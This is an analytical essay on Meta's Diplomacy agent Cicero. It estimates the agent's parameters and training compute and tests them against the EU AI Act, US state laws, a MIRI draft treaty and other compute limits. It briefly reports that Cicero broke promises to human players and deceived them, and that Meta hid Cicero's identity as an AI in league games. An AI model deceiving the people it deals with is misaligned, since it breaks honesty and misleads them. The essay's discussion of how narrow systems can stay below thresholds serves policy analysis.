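A limited search found no full-press games between people and any agent newer than Cicero, though it covered the period since December 2025 only thinly. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues still took their examples of Diplomacy against people from Diplodocus and Cicero. The most recent games with human players, from 2024, used Cicero.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each winter for having more centres than units and nobody wins outright. Its games last four game years, with five rounds of messages per phase. The scoring rewards restraint as well as conquest, so a good score cannot substitute for a result in the ordinary game.

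Li and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to label messages from past human games on webDiplomacy with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tactics more tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. These correlations do not show that the messages caused the gains, since a player who is already doing well has more to offer and more people to talk to. How often a player used each tactic also depended heavily on how much the player wrote.

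## How much computing Cicero used, and whether limits on training would have stopped it

Meta AI described Cicero as starting from a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. That is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 inside DipLLM, one of the smallest general language models that researchers have tried at Diplomacy. The 2.7 billion figure leaves out most of the program, and it is not enough to tell whether a legal limit would have applied, because laws and proposals count training compute, not parameters. Meta's papers give no total for Cicero's training compute, but they contain enough detail for a rough estimate.

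### Counting the parameters

The 2.7 billion parameters belong to the dialogue model, which Meta built from R2C2. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) describes R2C2 as having 22 encoder layers, which read the input, and 22 decoder layers, which write the output. Each layer has a width of 2,048 and an inner width of 8,192. An encoder layer needs 4 × 2,048² parameters to combine information from different tokens and 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 to process the result, about 50 million in all. A decoder layer needs about 67 million because it also has parameters for using the encoder's output. The 44 layers therefore have about 2.6 billion parameters, and the vocabulary adds another 0.1 billion.

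Bakhtin and colleagues list the other models in the program. Most of them started from BART-large, a language model with about 0.4 billion parameters.

| Part of Cicero | What it does in play | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Writes messages | 2.7 billion |
| 16 classifiers | Reject nonsense | 6.5 billion |
| Imitation model | Supplies the anchor policy | 0.4 billion |
| Model of what people discuss | Helps choose the recipient's part of the intent | 0.4 billion |
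| Message scheduler | Decides whether to write | 0.4 billion |
| Policy and value networks | Suggest moves and estimate final scores | A few million |
| Total | | About 10.4 billion |

By this count Cicero was slightly larger than DipLLM, and its nonsense filters had more than twice as many parameters as the model that wrote the messages. The networks trained by self-play were far smaller, with ten layers of width 224, or about 3 million parameters, plus a small decoder that turned the result into orders.

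### Estimating the training compute

For language models, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta published.

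The dialogue model learned from about 12.9 million messages. The program cut inputs off at 2,048 tokens and messages at 512, so one pass over the data takes at most

6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁶) × 2,560 ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The true figure is probably less than half of this. Few messages come close to 512 tokens, and the input goes mainly through the encoder, which has less than half the parameters.

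The number of passes through the training data is harder to establish. Bakhtin and colleagues report 100,000 training steps on 256 V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips released in 2017, but not how many messages each chip handled per step. With one message per chip, training would have covered 25.6 million examples, or about two passes, and used 10²¹ FLOP. With eight, it would have made sixteen passes and used nearly 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

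Training the base model, R2C2, on internet text took more computing. Shuster and colleagues used 128 V100s for about 25 days. A V100 can do at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, so the chips could have done at most 3.5 × 10²² operations in that time. Large training runs rarely keep chips near their peak. Assuming they averaged 30% of peak, the total was about 10²² FLOP.

The size of the dataset gives a check on the estimate of 10²² FLOP, which implies that the model processed about 640 billion tokens over the 500,000 steps. R2C2's training text contained about 100 billion tokens, and one pass over it would take 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Shuster and colleagues also used 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, and they did not say how many times the model saw each text. The estimate is plausible but may be somewhat high.

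Self-play is the largest uncertainty. Meta's instructions for Cicero's code, reproduced in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, include a command for repeating the self-play that requests 256 graphics processors, but they do not give the length of the run. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Meta's earlier self-play program, DORA, used a similar amount of hardware, with 192 processors on 24 machines. The table assumes that Cicero's processors were V100s, which Meta used for the other models, and that they ran for 30 days at 30% of their peak.

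| Part | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 128 V100s for 25 days at 30% of peak | 1 × 10²² |
| Dialogue model | Two passes over the messages | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 16 classifiers | One pass each over the real messages and as many corrupted ones | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Four other models based on BART-large | One example per chip per step | Under 1 × 10²¹ |
| Self-play | 256 V100s for 30 days at 30% of peak | 2.5 × 10²² |
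| Total | | About 4 × 10²² |

One of the four other models labelled the training messages and did not run during games. The table leaves out the original training of BART-large and any experiments that Meta discarded.

If the assumptions are roughly right, the smallest networks in Cicero used the most training compute, because they learned from games Cicero played against itself. But small networks often use graphics processors inefficiently, so the figure for self-play may be several times too high. Without self-play, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²².

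A much larger total would have been hard to reach. Even if the 256 chips had always run at peak speed, self-play would have needed 36 days to use 10²³ FLOP, nearly a year to use 10²⁴ and almost ten years to use 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates models' training compute, calls its least reliable figures "speculative", meaning they could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. If the estimate of 4 × 10²² were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.2 × 10²⁴.

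In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) counted 81 "large-scale" models, which it defined as those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The paper equated this threshold with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Cicero was probably below the threshold.

### The machines it played on

In its league games, Cicero ran on seven machines, one for each opponent and one for the orders. Each machine had eight V100s. Together the 56 chips had a peak speed of 7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as seven H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A single server with eight H100s could in principle match them.

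Cicero used most of this hardware for conversation. Planning took much less computing. For each of the six opponents, the planner ran 256 rounds and compared up to 70 sets of orders in each, 35 for Cicero and 35 for the opponent, so it had up to about 108,000 positions to evaluate. With 3 million parameters and an input of 89 items (81 locations, seven players and one item for the game as a whole), one evaluation takes about half a billion operations. Evaluating all the positions takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations, which one V100 at peak speed could do in less than half a second.

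In practice the planner was slower, because it also had to predict the other five players' orders and work out the results of each combination of orders. But a limit on chips strict enough to hamper Cicero's planning would also have stopped a lot of ordinary software.

A count of training compute also leaves out the compute Cicero used for planning. Cicero played for 72 hours in the league, so its machines could have done at most 1.8 × 10²¹ operations in all forty games, less than a tenth of the estimate for training. Planning can take a much larger share of the compute in a program that plans for longer before each move, and a limit on training alone would not count it.

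### The thresholds in force and one proposal

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained at this scale, in 2023, and more than 30 had followed by June 2025. Training a model at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 4 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $75,000 today, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments.

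The AI Act also has lighter duties for general-purpose models below that threshold. The European Commission's guidance uses 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose, but the model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can classify a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

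California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, favours much lower limits. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP before starting them, and could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The draft would also place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring.

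| Rule | Threshold | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP and a wide range of abilities | Probably below, and too specialized |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 250 times below |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 2,500 times below |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 25 times below |
| MIRI draft, advance reports | 10²² FLOP | Near the line or above it |
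| MIRI draft, monitored clusters | 16 H100s | Above in training, below in play |

None of these limits would have stopped Cicero. The European and American laws would not have applied to it, and they impose duties on developers rather than banning models. Under the MIRI draft, Meta would probably have had to report at least one training run and train on monitored machines. By peak speed, the 256 V100s that trained the dialogue model equal about 32 H100s, and the 128 that trained R2C2 equal 16.2, just over the draft's threshold for monitoring.

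The comparison depends on whether a regulator counts Cicero as one system or as the more than twenty models that Meta trained separately. Most thresholds apply to one model at a time. By that count, the dialogue model used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP including its base model, and the self-play networks perhaps 2.5 × 10²². The MIRI draft's monitoring of clusters avoids this difficulty because it applies whatever people train on them.

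### What a limit on training misses

Park and colleagues cited Cicero to support rules on deceptive systems, while Marcus and Davis and a LessWrong commenter discussed what it implied about the size of language models. None of them applied it to limits on training compute, so the argument below is an inference from Cicero's size and the thresholds above.

A training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is useful if dangerous abilities appear mainly in models trained with at least that much computation. Cicero negotiated with people, predicted what they would do, acted on those predictions and sometimes broke its promises. It was trained with only about 0.4% of the threshold amount, so a regulator who looked only for large training runs would not have noticed it.

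Training compute was a very poor guide to strategic ability in Diplomacy. Without special help, GPT-4 lost nearly all its games against copies of Cicero, yet the European training-compute threshold covers GPT-4 and not Cicero. GPT-4 may still be the riskier model overall, since it can write computer code and answer questions about chemistry and Cicero cannot.

The simulated matches showed that much of Cicero's skill came from the planner and its value function, which together added only a few million parameters.

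R2C2 had already shown something similar in a different task. Shuster and colleagues gave it a search engine and had people judge its continuations of prompts about recent news. It invented facts in 42% of its continuations and mentioned recent developments in 19%. For a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 65 times as many, the figures were 62% and 4%. The two models were about equally likely to write something true. GPT-3 had no access to the news, so this was a test of what a search engine adds and doesn't show that the smaller model was better in general.

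Engineers added what each language model lacked, giving Cicero a planner and R2C2 current information. A threshold based on the language model's training does not account for the effect of such additions.

### What else Cicero needed

Defenders of compute limits can reply that Cicero could plan and negotiate only within a single game. Limits on training compute are meant for systems with broad abilities, because those are harder to contain and test. On this view, the limits are not meant to stop a program that deceives people in one board game.

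This seems right for the European Act, which defines general-purpose models by the range of things they can do. But the reply gives weaker support to the claim that limits on compute would prevent strategic deception in general, because someone could build a separate narrow system for another kind of negotiation, and each system could stay under the threshold.

Such a system would need its own data, as Cicero needed webDiplomacy's records of 125,261 human games. Few activities have produced records like these, in which thousands of people negotiate under fixed rules and the next moves show the outcome of every agreement. A company's emails, for example, would seldom show what each side planned or whether it kept its word.

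Data may therefore have been a tighter limit on Cicero than computing. Only the researchers could use webDiplomacy's messages, and Meta did not release them with the code. If webDiplomacy had refused to share them, Meta would have had to find another source of conversations, and more chips would not have helped much.

Once someone has trained a model, however, others no longer need all of the data. Meta offered Cicero's trained models to people who asked for a password, under a licence that rules out commercial use. According to the instructions, anybody with enough computing power can rerun the self-play from these models without any records of human games. Restricting data therefore protects against copies only if the trained models are also hard to get.

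Cicero also needed an exact simulator. The rules of Diplomacy are short, and a program can work out the result of any set of orders without error. This let Cicero generate its own games during self-play and let its planner compare 108,000 positions. A planner for a real diplomatic dispute would have no such rules. It would have to guess how a government might react to a threat, and errors in those guesses would affect every later step.

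Cicero's method needs a simulator, which seems the best reason to doubt that it would transfer easily to more dangerous tasks. But a small planner could be more capable than its size suggests in areas where simulators are good or where a program can try things out directly, such as trading in a simulated market or attacking a copy of a computer network.

### Later agents and cheaper training

The later Diplomacy agents DipLLM and Richelieu provide a test of these replies. They roughly matched Cicero in games between programs, without using Meta's collection of human conversations. Both still depended on human data, because DipLLM learned from DipNet, which had imitated people, and both agents' language models were trained on a large part of the internet. But others had already done that training, and the builders of a new agent could reuse it.

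These agents also show why parameters are a misleading measure. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is about 18 times the estimate for all of Cicero. DipLLM is thus a slightly smaller program than Cicero that depends on much more training compute. Most of this compute went into general abilities that the game hardly uses.

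By the same rule, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one of the stronger models in Duffy and colleagues' tests, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 are both below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The MIRI draft would ban training a new model like Llama 3.3, but not one like the smaller Llama 3.

Neither limit would affect copies of the models that people have already downloaded. The draft treaty does cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, but teaching an 8-billion-parameter model from 500 Diplomacy games would take far less. Even training the dialogue model on nearly 13 million messages probably used only about a hundredth of the cap.

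This weakens the argument that small strategic agents are narrow. A general model that learns Diplomacy can often still write letters or explain a tax form, and it could learn another kind of negotiation next. The later agents have not yet been tested against people in full-press games.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model trained in 2028 could match one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 with only about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A law that kept its threshold at 10²⁵ would then fail to cover models as capable as those it was written to regulate.

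Faster chips make the same training run cheaper. R2C2's training took about 77,000 hours of V100 time. At the same fraction of peak speed, it would take about 9,700 hours of H100 time, which would cost roughly $19,000 at $2 an hour. A university department could pay for this, but could not realistically have paid to train a model near 10²⁵ FLOP.

MIRI's team anticipated the problem, and its draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient and allow the thresholds to fall over time. These measures protect the limit, but they require governments to judge which research counts, and much of Cicero's design consisted of ideas about planning rather than training language models. A reviewer in 2021 probably would not have stopped a team working on a board game.

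A fixed threshold does better against the risk its supporters care about most. If each year's most capable systems continue to need the largest training runs, a limit on those runs can hold those systems back even while small specialized programs below the limit improve. Cicero is evidence against using the same limit to test whether a particular system can bargain or mislead, but not against this claim, because nobody has suggested that it was among the most generally capable systems of 2022.

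### Rules about what a system does

Rules can also depend on what a system does, whatever its size. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", categories that the EU's AI Act also uses. Their proposal covers specialized programs like Cicero as well as general language models. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess and reduce the risks, keep records, document how the systems work, arrange for human oversight and secure the systems against attack.

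Such a rule would have covered Cicero despite its small size, but it would also cover a lot of harmless software. Park and colleagues' list of deceptive systems includes Pluribus, a poker program that bluffs, and AlphaStar, a program for the video game *StarCraft II* that sends troops to one place to distract from an attack elsewhere. Bluffing is part of good play in both games. If the ability to deceive is enough to make a system high-risk, a poker program on a phone would have to meet the same requirements as a program that screens job applicants.

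The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because it is based mainly on how a system is used. Its high-risk list includes systems that affect people's jobs, credit and education, but not systems that play board games. The Act does prohibit some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and losing a game of Diplomacy would not qualify. A developer who adapted Cicero's method to sell financial products would be in a different position. Regulating systems by their use seems more workable than regulating them by their ability to deceive, though it leaves a gap before anyone decides how to use a system.

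Deception is also hard to measure, as Wongkamjan and colleagues' count of broken commitments showed. A regulator would have needed game records and expert readers to compare Cicero with the people it played. Training compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can calculate it before training the model.

Park and colleagues also support "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from people. This rule is easier to check, and it would have applied to the forty league games, in which Meta kept Cicero's identity secret. In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues mentioned laws requiring such disclosure in commercial or political settings as a possible safeguard, citing a 2018 Californian law, but an online Diplomacy league is neither commercial nor political.

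Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so it might not have applied to an experiment like Meta's. Disclosure would not have stopped Cicero from playing well either, since it did so in later games with people who knew it was an AI.

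In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, combines limits on compute with rules about abilities. He argues that the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He wants society to build "tool AI" instead, which would lack at least one of these properties and stay under human control. He also proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system.

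Cicero would have been far inside both of Aguirre's numerical limits, since its 56 chips could do less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁰ operations a second. By his other test, it was clearly not general, but it was very good at one task and had limited autonomy, choosing its orders and sending its messages without anyone's approval. His scheme would probably permit it, but with more supervision than a calculator or a chess program needs.

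The classification would change if a developer combined a similar planner with a general language model. The combined system could have Cicero's autonomy and skill as well as the generality Cicero lacked, and the planner might add only a few million parameters. A regulator applying a training threshold would see the language model's size, but would have to examine the whole system to notice the change.
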